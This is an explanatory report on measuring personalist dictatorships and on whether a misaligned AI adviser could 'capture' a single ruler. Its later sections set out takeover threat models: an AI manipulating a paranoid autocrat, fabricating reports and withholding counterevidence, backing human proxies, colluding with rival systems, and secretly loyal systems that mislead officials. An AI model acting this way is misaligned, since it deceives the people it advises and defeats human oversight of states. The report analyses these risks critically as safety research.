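# Personalist dictatorships and the capture of a single ruler by an AI adviser

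## What a personalist dictatorship is and how personal rule is measured

A personalist dictatorship is an autocracy whose leader has taken personal control over policy, appointments and the security services from the group that brought him to power. Most dictators come to office with partners, such as fellow officers who joined the coup, a party that won a civil war, or relatives in a ruling family. In many autocracies those partners keep enough power to refuse the leader and sometimes to replace him, but in a personalist dictatorship they have lost it. Well-known examples are Muammar Qaddafi's Libya, Saddam Hussein's Iraq and Idi Amin's Uganda.

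Political scientists have studied personalist dictatorships for decades, mostly to explain why they fight wars, how they handle their economies and how they fall. More recently, these regimes have come up in arguments about misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers and users did not intend. Developers train AI systems rather than writing out their aims line by line, so a system's aims can differ from the intended ones without anyone noticing. Some writers argue that a personalist dictatorship would be the easiest kind of state for a misaligned AI to take over, because the system would have to win over only one person. Testing that claim requires knowing which regimes count as personalist and how personal rule compares across countries.

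### Four kinds of autocracy

Most researchers start from a classification that the American political scientist Barbara Geddes introduced in a 1999 article on democratization. She sorted dictatorships by who could constrain the dictator. Some had a dominant party that could do so, some had a military that ruled as an institution, and the rest, which she called personalist, had neither a strong party nor a unified officer corps to constrain him. Geddes wanted to know which dictatorships break down and why, and she left out monarchies, some rarer forms and any autocracy that lasted less than three years. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) describes a later data set that includes monarchies and aims to cover all but the smallest autocracies since the Second World War.

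Mexico under the Institutional Revolutionary Party is a clear example of party-based rule. The party governed for most of the twentieth century, while each of its presidents held great power for a single six-year term and then left office. Argentina was a military regime from 1976 to 1983, ruled by a junta of the army, navy and air force commanders. After General Leopoldo Galtieri lost the Falklands War in 1982, his fellow officers replaced him with another general. Saudi Arabia is a monarchy in which the royal family has at times acted collectively. In 1964, senior princes deposed King Saud in favour of his brother Faisal. In Qaddafi's Libya, by contrast, no committee of officers or party congress could vote the ruler out. Qaddafi took power in 1969 at the head of a group of young officers, outlasted or sidelined most of them, and ruled until rebels backed by foreign air power killed him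 in 2011.

Qaddafi's case also shows why a regime led by an officer is not always classed as military. A rival dataset by José Antonio Cheibub, Jennifer Gandhi and James Raymond Vreeland counts an autocracy as military if the dictator wears a uniform or ever wore one. That rule is easy to apply and requires little judgement, but it groups a general who answers to other generals with a general who has jailed them. Those situations are nearly opposite for anyone studying how dictators make decisions. Geddes and colleagues therefore reserve "military" for an officer whom other officers constrain, and class the military strongman as personalist.

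### What the researchers counted

The unit of analysis in these data is the regime, rather than the country or the leader. Geddes and colleagues define a regime as the basic formal and informal rules that determine which group leaders can come from and who influences policy and the choice of leader. Egypt's regime continued after Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, because his successor, Hosni Mubarak, came from the same inner circle. Iran had one autocratic regime under the two Pahlavi shahs and another after clerics took over in 1979, with no democratic period in between.

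The team identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, in independent countries with more than a million inhabitants. Split into years, that makes 4,587 observations, each one a country in a given year. (On the web page headed *Ruling Party Personalism Data Set*, Frantz describes the same data more loosely, as covering over 200 regimes in 122 countries.)

A regime can start in three ways. Usually, somebody takes power undemocratically. The team count a takeover as undemocratic unless it happens through a reasonably fair, competitive election in which at least a tenth of the population is entitled to vote, an indirect version of such an election, or a constitutional succession to someone who won one. An elected government can also end democratic rule itself, for instance by arresting the opposition, and the regime then starts on the date of that act. Finally, the military can allow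 elections but ban a party that many people would have voted for, or dictate policy in important areas.

The team code the end of a regime in much the same way. A regime ends when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when force removes the government and a different regime replaces it, or when insiders change the rules so much that a different group supplies the leaders. Coups are harder to classify. If one officer topples another and the same group stays in charge, the team record a change of leader. If the coup brings in officers from a different ethnic group, in a country where politics is organised around ethnicity, they record a new regime.

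*Autocratic Regime Data* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) classifies dictatorships by who controls policy, the selection of leaders and the security apparatus. A regime is labelled personalist if that control lies with a narrow group around one man, rather than with a ruling party, a royal family or the military as an institution, each of which has its own label. Many regimes don't fit neatly into one of these categories, so there are ten labels in all, including hybrids such as party-personal and military-personal, oligarchy (South Africa before 1994, where most of the population had no vote) and indirect military rule.

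The people who gathered the evidence answered factual questions, such as who ran the security apparatus and whether the dictator had killed or jailed other officers. The three scholars then decided what the answers showed about how personalist the regime was. This removes some of the judgement and leaves the rest to the scholars, who posted their reasons for each start and end date online.

The labels do seem to reflect real differences between regimes. Using separate data on what happens to leaders after they lose office, Geddes and colleagues found that 69 per cent of personalist dictators ended up in exile, in prison or dead, against 37 per cent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Coercion of some kind ended more than 80 per cent of the personalist regimes that fell. They also found that the personalist share of the world's autocracies rose steadily after 1946, and by 2010 personalist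 rule rivalled party rule as the most common type.

### From a label to a yearly score

A regime keeps one label for its whole life, so the label reveals little about how much depended on one man in a particular year. China has been classified as party-based since 1949, both when Mao Zedong dominated the party and when his successors shared power within it. The last Shah of Iran's regime is classified as a monarchy, even though he made the basic decisions on domestic politics, foreign policy and oil with a small group of advisers he had picked himself.

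For that reason Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018), moved from types to degrees. Personalism in this sense is the degree to which power in a regime lies with the leader himself, and the authors measure it year by year, in every kind of autocracy, with eight yes-or-no indicators:

- The leader personally controls the security apparatus.
- He has created a paramilitary force loyal to himself, outside the regular army.
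- He controls who sits on the ruling party's executive committee.
- That committee merely approves what he has decided.
- He personally controls appointments to high office.
- He has founded a new party to support the regime.
- He controls promotions in the military, and uses them to favour loyal officers.
- He purges officers, by jailing or killing them without a fair trial.

One could simply add up the yeses. The authors used a latent-trait model instead, the kind of model that examiners use to grade tests. An examiner cannot see a pupil's ability, only the answers, and some questions are harder than others and some separate strong pupils from weak ones better than others. Here the leader's personal power takes the place of ability. The standard version gives the chance of a "yes" on an indicator as

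P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the leader's unseen level of personal power, b is how much power a leader typically has before the indicator turns to "yes", and a is how sharply the indicator separates leaders above that point from leaders below it. With a = 2 and b = 1, a leader at θ = 0 has a 12 per cent chance of a "yes", a leader at 1 has an even chance and a leader at 2 has an 88 per cent chance. A computer estimates a and b for every indicator and θ for every leader in every year, looking for the values that best fit the whole table of answers.

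A simplified example shows how the score changes. Suppose that leaders are either weak (−1), middling (0) or strong (+1), and that the three types are equally common. A weak leader has a 20 per cent chance of a "yes" on each of the eight indicators, a middling leader 50 per cent and a strong one 80 per cent. An imaginary general seizes power with a group of colonels. In his first year he controls only appointments and military promotions. By the fourth year he has founded a party, chosen its executive committee and taken over the secret police. By the ninth year the committee approves whatever he sends it, a presidential guard answers to him alone, and several of the colonels are in prison.

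The fourth year has five yeses and three noes. The chance of that record is 0.2⁵ × 0.8³, or about 0.0002, for a weak leader, 0.5⁸, or about 0.0039, for a middling one, and 0.8⁵ × 0.2³, or about 0.0026, for a strong one. Dividing each chance by the sum of all three gives the probability that the general is weak, middling or strong. The score is the average of −1, 0 and +1, weighted by those probabilities.

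| Year | Yeses | Weak | Middling | Strong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 8 | 73% | 27% | under 1% | −0.72 |
| 4 | 5 of 8 | 2% | 58% | 39% | 0.37 |
| 9 | 8 of 8 | under 1% | 2% | 98% | 0.98 |

The real model allows any value of θ and does not treat all indicators equally, but the logic is the same. It also makes the same main assumption, that the answers are independent of one another once the leader's power is given. That assumption is doubtful in places. A dictator who jails a dozen generals will probably fill their posts with friends, so one episode can produce two yeses, which the model counts as two separate pieces of evidence.

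### Is personalism just another word for autocracy?

A personalism score is of little use if it only measures how undemocratic a country is. Wright (2021), in *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, examined this with historical data on dozens of features of dictatorships. He estimated which features occur together instead of assuming the familiar types, and found three dimensions that change over time: party dominance, military rule and personalism. These match the types in the older literature quite well, but each regime has a position on all three, so a country like North Korea can be described as having both a ruling party that reaches into every workplace and a leader whom the party cannot restrain.

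Wright also found his dimensions to be orthogonal to the usual scales of democracy and autocracy, so a country's score on those scales barely helps predict its score on his. For example, a dictator can let an opposition newspaper publish and still make every important decision himself. Wright's finding fits an earlier, cruder comparison, in which Geddes and colleagues set their regime types against Polity, an index that scores countries from −10 to 10 on features such as competitive elections and limits on the executive. Personalist and military dictatorships scored about the same, and usually somewhat higher than monarchies and party regimes. When Wright compared his dimensions with existing typologies, he found that the yearly information on personalism was what the typologies lacked.

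A second approach to measuring personal power lacks this independence because it pools existing measures. One such index combines eight. Four concern limits on the executive and its conduct: how far the legislature can investigate it, how far it obeys the courts, how corrupt it is, and Polity's rating of executive constraints. Two more measure how long leaders stay in office and how often they change. The last two are scholars' overall judgments of whether a regime is personalist, one of them taken from the data of Geddes and her co-authors. A latent-trait model estimates a weight for each measure. Court and legislative constraints and the Polity rating get the most weight, the two scholarly judgments get somewhat less, and length of tenure gets hardly any.

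The low weight on tenure is an advantage because the tenure measures behave oddly. One gives every regime the maximum personalism score in its first year, when by definition only one person has led it. The other averages over a regime's whole life, so it gives Lenin, Stalin and Brezhnev the same score. A larger problem is that the pooled index relies heavily on whether courts and legislatures can check a president. Such checks are a large part of what people mean by democracy, so the index will tend to score dictatorships as more personalist than democracies whether or not one man runs them. The index is still useful for long comparisons because it covers democracies and reaches back well before 1946. The eight indicators of 2018 are better for distinguishing a dictator who rules through a strong politburo from one who has emptied it, because they concern his relations with his own party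 and army.

*Personalism in Dictatorships*, a newer index published as an online data explorer, scores 497 autocratic leaders in 123 countries on eleven yes-or-no indicators. Software collects the indicators from Wikidata, Wikipedia and a library of national constitutions. Four concern power, such as a presidency for life or relatives in government posts. The other seven concern the cult of personality, including statues, place names, grand titles, a public holiday on the leader's birthday and the leader's face on banknotes. Anyone can rerun the code, which is an advantage over a dataset that took years of reading to compile.

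The coding is crude, though. A leader gets credit for a banknote portrait if his surname appears within 300 characters of a word like "banknote" in an article on the country's currency, so a son may well get credit for his father's portrait. Each leader also has a single score for his whole career, so a dictator who took fifteen years to break his party's power gets the same score for his first year as for his last. More basically, statues are doubtful evidence of who makes decisions. A party can build a cult around a leader it still controls, or around a dead one, and a ruler who controls every security service may not want monuments.

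### Silence in the record and hindsight

All these measures depend on written records, and dictatorships are secretive. The web-based index's software could match only about 1,075 of 2,090 spells in office since 1946, counting both democrats and autocrats, to a Wikidata entry. Obscure autocrats are more likely to be missing than famous ones. For the leaders it covers, the index scores an indicator drawn from Wikidata as "no" when the database has no entry, so a ruler whose statues nobody has listed is scored the same as a ruler who has none.

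The invented general shows how much this can matter. In his fourth year he had five yeses and three noes, and scored 0.37. Suppose the three noes were really blanks, because no outsider knew whether he had purged officers or raised a private guard. A latent-trait model can leave blanks out and use only the five answers it has, which raises his score to 0.91. The whole difference comes from treating the blanks as missing rather than as noes. Leaving blanks out is safe only if they are unrelated to the true answers. In a police state they often are related, since a ruler who controls the security services also controls what anyone learns about them.

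Hindsight is harder to correct for, because researchers coded most of these regimes years afterwards, from histories written by people who already knew how the regimes had ended. If a dictator ruled for thirty years and died of natural causes, historians will have looked for the moment when he broke his rivals, and will usually have found one. A dictator who did the same things in his second year but fell to a coup in his third is more likely to be described as a weak leader who overreached. Asking coders for facts rather than impressions reduces this bias, but it cannot supply facts that no historian thought worth recording. Rulers now in office present the opposite problem, because the memoirs and archives that would settle the question do not exist yet.

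The scores are still good enough to distinguish Qaddafi from a Mexican president, and probably to show a ruler's power growing over a decade. Small differences between the scores of two living dictators are much less reliable.

### Capture, and what it would take

A personalism score describes a ruler's power over other people, whereas the argument about AI concerns an adviser's power over the ruler. In this report, "capture" means that an adviser whose aims differ from the ruler's has lasting control over his important decisions, while the ruler still believes that he makes them. The adviser might be a minister, a mystic, a private secretary or an AI system that regularly supplies the ruler with analysis and recommendations.

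Each part of that definition excludes some cases. If an energy adviser persuades a president to build a dam, but the president consulted two other people, could have refused, and rejects the same adviser's pipeline plan a month later, that is ordinary influence, which every government depends on. If the adviser honestly believes the dam will hold and it bursts, the president has had bad advice, possibly with terrible results, but the adviser shared his goal and was wrong about how to achieve it. The definition also excludes an AI system that flatters a ruler because flattery earned it good ratings in training. Such a system may do great harm to his judgement without steering him towards any goal of its own.

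A coup also differs from capture in that the ruler knows he has lost power, whether officers arrest him or leave him in the palace and sign decrees in his name. A captured ruler still gives the orders, his subordinates obey because the orders really are his, and nobody has an obvious moment to resist. Delegation is more similar to capture. A ruler who finds budgets dull and hands them to his finance minister has not been captured as long as he knows what he has given away and could take it back. If the minister then keeps him from seeing any figure that might make him want it back, the delegation begins to turn into capture, with no sharp line between the two.

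This makes capture hard to prove. The ruler will sincerely deny it, and an adviser who always seems to get his way may just be good at guessing what the ruler already wants. Convincing evidence would have to show that the adviser had his own aims and that, over a long period, the ruler's decisions followed those aims when the two men's interests differed, but historical records seldom show both.

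The danger capture would pose in a given country depends on three further things. Susceptibility is the chance that an adviser can steer this particular ruler. Reach is how much the ruler alone decides what the state does. Stakes are the resources the state commands, such as money, weapons and computing power. Together they make up a regime's exposure. They combine more like a product than a sum, because if any one of them is near zero, exposure is low even when the other two are high. For example, a gullible prime minister has little reach if his cabinet can overrule him. The absolute ruler of a poor island may be both gullible and unchecked, but an adviser who captured him would gain little money and few weapons.

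Most of the eight 2018 indicators bear on reach. A leader who picks the ministers, runs the secret police and controls the party committee can act on a decision with few people able to stop him. The indicators have no bearing on stakes, and their bearing on susceptibility is unclear. Purges may remove the people who would have warned a ruler about a manipulative adviser, but a ruler who has survived by purging is also used to suspecting everyone near him. The coders recorded who controlled the army and the party, but not whom the dictator trusted or who drafted the papers he read, so two rulers with identical scores could differ greatly in how easily an adviser could steer them.

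## The case that a single ruler is the easiest target

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari made the best-known version of the argument in *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI. It appears in the chapter "Totalitarianism: All Power to the Algorithms?", and he repeated it in interviews about the book.

In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with the magazine *Noema*, Harari describes a dictatorship as a network in which all information flows to one hub and all orders come out of it. In a democracy, companies, associations and private citizens make many decisions without asking the centre, and elections, courts and free media can correct the centre's mistakes. This centralisation was a handicap for dictatorships in the twentieth century, because the people running the Soviet Union could not process information fast enough. AI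 might remove that handicap, because the extra data that overwhelms human officials makes AI systems better. A dictator therefore has a strong reason to put AI at the centre of his state, but Harari warns that he would be letting in a subordinate more powerful than himself.

Autocrats have usually had more to fear from subordinates than from popular uprisings. Harari points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while generals, governors, wives and cousins killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. The comparison is somewhat weak because the Roman Empire had no democratic movement for an emperor to fear. It also counts emperors who were murdered together with those who were controlled. The relevant emperors are those who stayed on the throne while someone else controlled them, as the guard commander Sejanus nearly did with Tiberius. Harari's claim that "whoever controls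 that person controls the empire" applies to these cases.

He also thinks autocrats are easy to control because they tend to be extremely paranoid, and courtiers in the sultanates and in imperial China learned to exploit their fears. He says an AI could manipulate Vladimir Putin or Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, as easily as "stealing candy from a baby". A ruler who is sure that someone is plotting against him mainly wants to know who, and an adviser he believes on that question can choose which of his ministers will fall.

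A democracy would be much harder for an AI to take over in this way than a dictatorship, where it would need to manipulate only one person. In another interview, Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that even an AI that had learned to manipulate the American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large corporations and campaign groups.

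*Nexus* opens with the claim that human power always comes from large numbers of people cooperating. A ruler whose officials obey him already has that cooperation, so an AI that captured him would not need robots or an army. Harari considers such an "algorithmic takeover" far more likely than a robot rebellion, and he thinks the only thing missing is enough trust in the algorithm among the people at the top.

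*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes how that trust could grow. An imaginary politician ignores an AI system's concerns about an infrastructure bill. His state later spends $40 million on emergency repairs, his approval rating collapses, and the system spends hours helping him recover. After that, he listens when it disagrees with him. When the system eventually lies to him, the lie looks like the good advice that came before it. The post assumes that AI systems outperform people at every job that can be done remotely and that developers have taken no precautions.

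### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. People close to an autocrat can gain control of his decisions, and some have done so. (Susceptibility)
2. An AI adviser can reach the same position, once the ruler trusts it and gets much of his information through it. (Susceptibility)
3. Autocrats tend to be paranoid, which makes them easier to manipulate than other people. (Susceptibility)
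4. Where one person decides everything, control of that person is control of the state. (Reach)
5. In a democracy other office-holders can block a leader whom an AI has won over, so the AI would have to win several of them. (Reach)

A state that one person controls would therefore be the easiest for a misaligned AI to take over. The two premises about reach are almost true by definition for a personalist dictatorship. The claim about paranoia is the weakest, because Harari bases it on a general impression of courts and courtiers, and a suspicious ruler may well suspect his computer too.

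The argument addresses only which rulers are easiest to capture, because none of its premises concern how much an AI would gain by capturing them.

### Making a ruler, or bargaining with one

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a post by another AI safety writer, addresses this gap. It argues that twentieth-century dictators had enough power for an AI's purposes because they could order their subjects to build whatever military infrastructure they needed, as Stalin did with the atomic bomb. A reader asked what an AI would do with such power if it still needed people to keep civilisation running. Another reader answered that it would use it to convince everyone that AI was safe and speed up the deployment of robots that could operate without people, and then take over.

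In the post, the AI would choose a human proxy and help him become ruler, whereas in Harari's account it would win over a ruler already in office. The post cites Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon as evidence that people can rise to power even without AI. An obvious objection is that these men were lucky in their times, and that nobody could have planned their rise. The post answers that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and that an AI could wait too. It could also back many ambitious people at once and put more effort into those who made progress. That is a reasonable answer, though it makes the project much larger and easier to notice than privately persuading one sitting president.

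The writer doesn't expect things to happen this way, because an AI would probably have quicker paths to power. The first targets in this account are the heads of AI companies, not heads of state, because the companies' systems write code that runs almost everywhere and talk to close to a billion people. Harari's reasoning about reach applies to these executives too, to the extent that one of them can decide what the company does.

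The AI researcher Carl Shulman has described a more open approach. The summary of his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), includes in a list of takeover methods that an AI could "offer tech and other advantages to collaborating countries". This would be an alliance rather than capture, because the government would know whom it was dealing with. The list also refers to countries, not their leaders, but a ruler who answers to nobody could presumably accept such an offer quickly and in secret, which a parliament could not.

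### One consent or three

How much safer are several office-holders than one? The numbers in the following calculation are invented. Suppose that an AI adviser has a 0.2 chance of winning over any one person, and that officials then carry out the resulting orders with probability 0.9. Suppose also that the states being compared command the same resources, so that stakes make no difference. If one ruler decides alone, the chance that the AI gets its way is

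0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Now take a state in which a president, a legislative leader and a chief justice must all consent, and each decides independently of the others. The AI has to win all three:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.0072

The state with a single ruler is 25 times as exposed. The two states would be equally exposed if the AI's chance of winning over the ruler fell to 0.008, since 0.008 × 0.9 = 0.0072. That is one chance in 125, compared with one in five for each of the other office-holders. On these numbers, a sceptic would have to show that dictators are 25 times harder to win over than judges and legislators, not just warier.

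The gap depends heavily on how persuasive the AI is:

| Chance of winning any one person | One ruler | Three independent consents | One ruler is more exposed by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.0001 | 400 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.0072 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 1.2 |

Requiring two extra consents hardly helps against an adviser that nearly always succeeds. This is a problem for Harari, because if an AI could manipulate Putin as easily as Harari thinks, it might manipulate senators easily too, and the democracy would be only slightly safer. His contrast between dictatorships and democracies is much stronger if autocrats are easier to manipulate than other people. If the adviser's chance of success is 0.9 with the ruler and 0.2 with everyone else, the dictatorship is more than a hundred times as likely to be captured as a democracy that requires three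 consents.

The three people who must consent could also be a party leader and two politburo members, each free to refuse him, and the result would still be 0.0072. *AI futures* (2026), a blog post about *Nexus*, names Russia and China together as centralised systems that are more susceptible to letting AI run things. By this arithmetic, the susceptibility of either country depends on how many people could refuse the leader. The argument therefore fits personalist dictatorships much better than dictatorships in general, and it also fits a democracy for any decision that its leader can take alone.

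### When everyone has the same adviser

Multiplying 0.2 by itself three times is correct only if the three office-holders make up their minds independently. Suppose instead that one AI advises all of them, and that it wins either all three or none. Once it has won the president it has won the others too, so the chance is

0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

which is the figure for the single ruler. The constitution hasn't changed, and three people must still consent, but the second and third consents no longer add any protection.

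A check works because a second person looks at the same question and may see something the first missed. If an AI has misled a president about a foreign threat, a legislative leader who has different information or reasons differently can stop him. But if the legislative leader asks the same AI, he will probably get the same facts and argument, adjusted to his own concerns. Their agreement will then look like confirmation and may make each of them more confident.

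The LessWrong post imagines this happening within a single office. The AI tells a politician that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away and leaves much of his work to his own AI. A think-tank report finds that the adviser's foreign policy suggestions have been consistently misguided, but an AI fabricated the report. Angry constituent letters arrive, some of them synthetic. When the politician asks for evidence on the other side, the AI gives him the weakest it can find. His half a dozen sources all lead back to the same AI, and if he dismisses the adviser, he loses someone who might have told him this.

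According to a reader of the post, British police banned Israeli fans from a football match and cited evidence that an AI system had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never took place. This was an error, not a scheme, but it shows how false information from an AI system can enter an official file, where the next reader takes it for a police finding.

Another reader objected that politicians have always had technical advisers with biases of their own, and that democracies have survived them. The post's author replied that a human adviser struggles to influence many decision-makers at once, and that politicians have so far done most of the important thinking themselves. An AI system can advise thousands of officials at once. In January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI inside the Pentagon's network, and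 that leading models would soon run on every network in his department. That would put a very large number of officials on a few systems, but they all work for one branch of government, and the calculation concerns a system shared between branches that are meant to check each other.

Sharing doesn't have to be complete to do damage. Suppose that nine times out of ten the three office-holders decide independently, and that one time in ten whatever wins one of them wins them all. The AI's chance with any one person is still 0.2, but its chance of getting its way is

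0.9 × (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.008) ≈ 0.024

or more than three times the figure for full independence. A modest overlap in what the three of them read could be enough for that.

Using several AI assistants also doesn't guarantee independent advice. Two assistants with different names may run on the same model, and two different models may summarise the same misleading report. The LessWrong post gives reasons to doubt that a rival AI would expose the lie. Rival systems might collude even if their goals differed, or might never see each other's work, and a politician who watched them argue might keep believing the one that had served him best.

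People who do some of their own checking are a simpler safeguard. If the president and the legislative leader share an AI that wins over both or neither, but the chief justice reads the documents herself and hears from people who disagree, the AI has to succeed twice. Its chance is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036, a fifth of its chance if all three relied on it.

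## The case that rulers are hard targets or the wrong ones

Most of those calculations assumed that an AI was as likely to win over a dictator as it was to win over a judge or a legislator. Dictators may be harder to win over. A ruler who has held power for twenty years among people who wanted his job has had plenty of practice at questioning advisers' motives. Writers on AI do not seem to have developed this point, but research on how autocrats survive supplies most of the argument.

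### Survivors are suspicious

A personalist dictator who trusts the wrong person can lose power, freedom or life. More than two-thirds of those whom Geddes and colleagues studied ended up in exile, in prison or dead. Trusting rulers therefore lose power faster than suspicious ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new dictators are trusting and half are suspicious, and that each year plotters overthrow 20 per cent of the trusting ones and 5 per cent of the suspicious ones. After ten years, 11 per cent of the trusting rulers and 60 per cent of the suspicious ones are still in office. About 85 per cent of the survivors are then suspicious, even if nobody's character has changed. The share would be higher if near misses made some trusting rulers suspicious.

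Long-serving dictators may also have little use for a highly competent adviser. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a working paper from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, models a dictator who represses his opponents. Repression makes him safer for now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, and so makes more mistakes. An AI system's main attraction is competence, and its loyalty is hard to check, especially if a foreign company built it, so a ruler like the one in the model might well reject it.

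The model also gives cause for concern, because the dictator ends up in an information bubble where subordinates who know better cannot stop a bad decision. An AI might gain his trust because it has no clan, no troops and no obvious wish to be president, and few people could then contradict it. Harari, in *The easiest way for an AI to seize power*, imagines an AI "ingratiating itself with some paranoid Tiberius", so he treats the suspicion that ought to protect a ruler as a weakness. The history of the real Tiberius supports both views. Sejanus rose partly by feeding the emperor's fear of rivals, but in AD 31 Tiberius turned on him and had him executed.

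A dictatorship would be as safe as the state with three independent office-holders only if the dictator's suspicion cut an AI's chance of capturing the dictator to the one in 125 calculated earlier. Few rulers are likely to be that careful with people, and their caution may not carry over to software.

### The ruler as the danger

Other writers worry more about what a ruler might do with an AI than about the AI capturing the ruler. The fullest account is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that if future AI systems surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons design, strategy and hacking, a small group or even one person could use them to seize power, including in an established democracy. They think the people most likely to try are the heads of leading AI projects, heads of state and military officials.

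Even a dictator currently needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their ability to refuse limits what he can order. AI systems that replaced them could be loyal to him alone. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a powerful rival rushes to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders without making clear which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. He would not need to automate the whole army to seize power, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

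An AI system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Forethought considers executives at AI companies the most likely culprits. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually the armed forces would buy one of them. *AI Integrity* (2026) distinguishes secret loyalties from simpler tampering, such as training a model on politically slanted data or teaching it to misbehave when it reads a trigger phrase. Forethought accepted in 2025 that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult, but expected this to become easier as AI systems took over more of AI development.

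The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have far better AI than everyone else. Rising costs or a government takeover could reduce the number of leading projects, and executives could demand access that their own staff lack. Forethought describes a scenario in which officers with sole use of the best hacking tools break into the AI system that most of the armed forces consult. They make it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded. Relying on a shared adviser is as damaging here as in the earlier calculation, but in this case human plotters control the adviser.

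*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, likewise lists as risks both takeover by AI itself and takeover by the humans who control superintelligence (AI far smarter than people).

A secret loyalty can also produce capture. A president might consult an AI system every day without knowing that it is loyal to the head of the company that built it. Forethought expects secretly loyal systems to give their master's opponents misleading advice. If the president follows such advice for years while believing that he makes his own decisions, the system has captured him. He would be no better off if the system's aims had arisen by accident in training. The difference matters more to an investigator, because somebody must have ordered a secret loyalty and may have left traces in the code or the training data, whereas nobody plans a misaligned aim.

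Forethought also points out that a plotter could stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share his goals, and that the coup might succeed until the systems took power for themselves. A dictator who replaced his officers with AI would have dismissed the people who might have refused an order that an AI talked him into giving. Forethought's argument is therefore compatible with Harari's, though Forethought ranks obedient AI above scheming AI as a danger. The argument depends on AI much more capable than anything available in April 2025, and most of its support comes from scenarios.

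### Errors that feed on themselves

*Spirals of Delusion*, an essay in *Foreign Affairs* by the political scientists Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), explains how an AI could ruin a ruler's judgement even if it had no aims and nobody had tampered with it. Henry Farrell has said he wrote the essay out of annoyance with Harari's earlier writing on how AI could help dictatorships.

Their argument begins with every government's need to find out whether its policies work. In a democracy, voters, journalists and opposition parties provide much of the answer. An autocrat has silenced many of these people, so he relies on secret opinion surveys, petitions and statistics, which officials often falsify because their careers depend on the numbers. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, appears to offer him a way to learn whether his subjects are content without the risk of letting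 them debate it, but the software has to learn from what frightened citizens and ambitious officials have put on record. The leader's ideology also affects what his staff ask the software to look for and how they read the results, so the findings he receives tend to reflect his own prejudices.

Acting on those results makes the next batch of data worse. The essay gives the example of software that learns to spot dissidents from arrest records. Suppose two provinces have equal numbers of dissidents, but the police dislike northerners and make 60 of the first 100 arrests in the north. If the software allocates police in proportion to past arrests, and arrests are proportional to the number of police, the next year's figures will again be 60 and 40, which will seem to confirm a difference that does not exist. If the software instead favours the apparent trouble spot by allocating police in proportion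 to the square of past arrests, the north's share of arrests rises to 69 per cent, then 84, then 96.

In a democracy the northerners could protest or seek redress with some chance of success, but in an autocracy protest is likely to lead to more arrests, which go into the same records. Farrell and his co-authors therefore expect autocrats who rely on machine learning to repeat their mistakes with growing confidence. They warn that this could strengthen factions that want to conquer territory, which would make the deluded ruler a danger to other countries too.

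Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, later described the essay's arguments as "plausibility claims" and pointed to firmer evidence from Eddie Yang. Yang applied a Chinese company's censorship model to 10 million social media posts and found that years of censorship and self-censorship had left such models with poor data to learn from. More data of the same kind barely helped, but uncensored Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved accuracy considerably. Yang tested software for censors, not an adviser to a ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) write more directly about rulers in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, arguing that AI can make distorted reports look like hard data and that leaders may then mistake measurement for knowledge.

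The Twitter result also gives Harari some support. The essay appeared before chatbots became popular, and it discussed large language models mainly as a source of disinformation. A modern chatbot is trained on text from all over the world, so it may be able to tell a ruler things about his country that his ministers are afraid to say. The more often it was right when they were wrong, the more reason he would have to rely on it.

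AI also shows little sign so far of bringing autocracies down. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026) concludes that it has neither given established autocracies total control nor weakened them. A reader of Farrell's post noted that China's regime had survived since 1949 with its old methods of informants and local reports, and doubted that it needed especially good data on public opinion. Regimes can evidently survive a good deal of ignorance, although their subjects may suffer for it.

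The spiral of error is not capture, because the software has no aims that differ from the ruler's. The remedies would also differ, since searching the AI for hidden goals would find nothing, while better data and officials who dared to contradict the results might help a great deal.

### Better targets than a dictator

Even if Harari is right that dictators are easy to manipulate, a misaligned AI might ignore most of them, because few dictatorships have much advanced AI or the computing power to run it. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* ranks the heads of AI companies above heads of state as targets. Forethought's analysis is about human plotters, but several of its points apply to an AI acting for itself.

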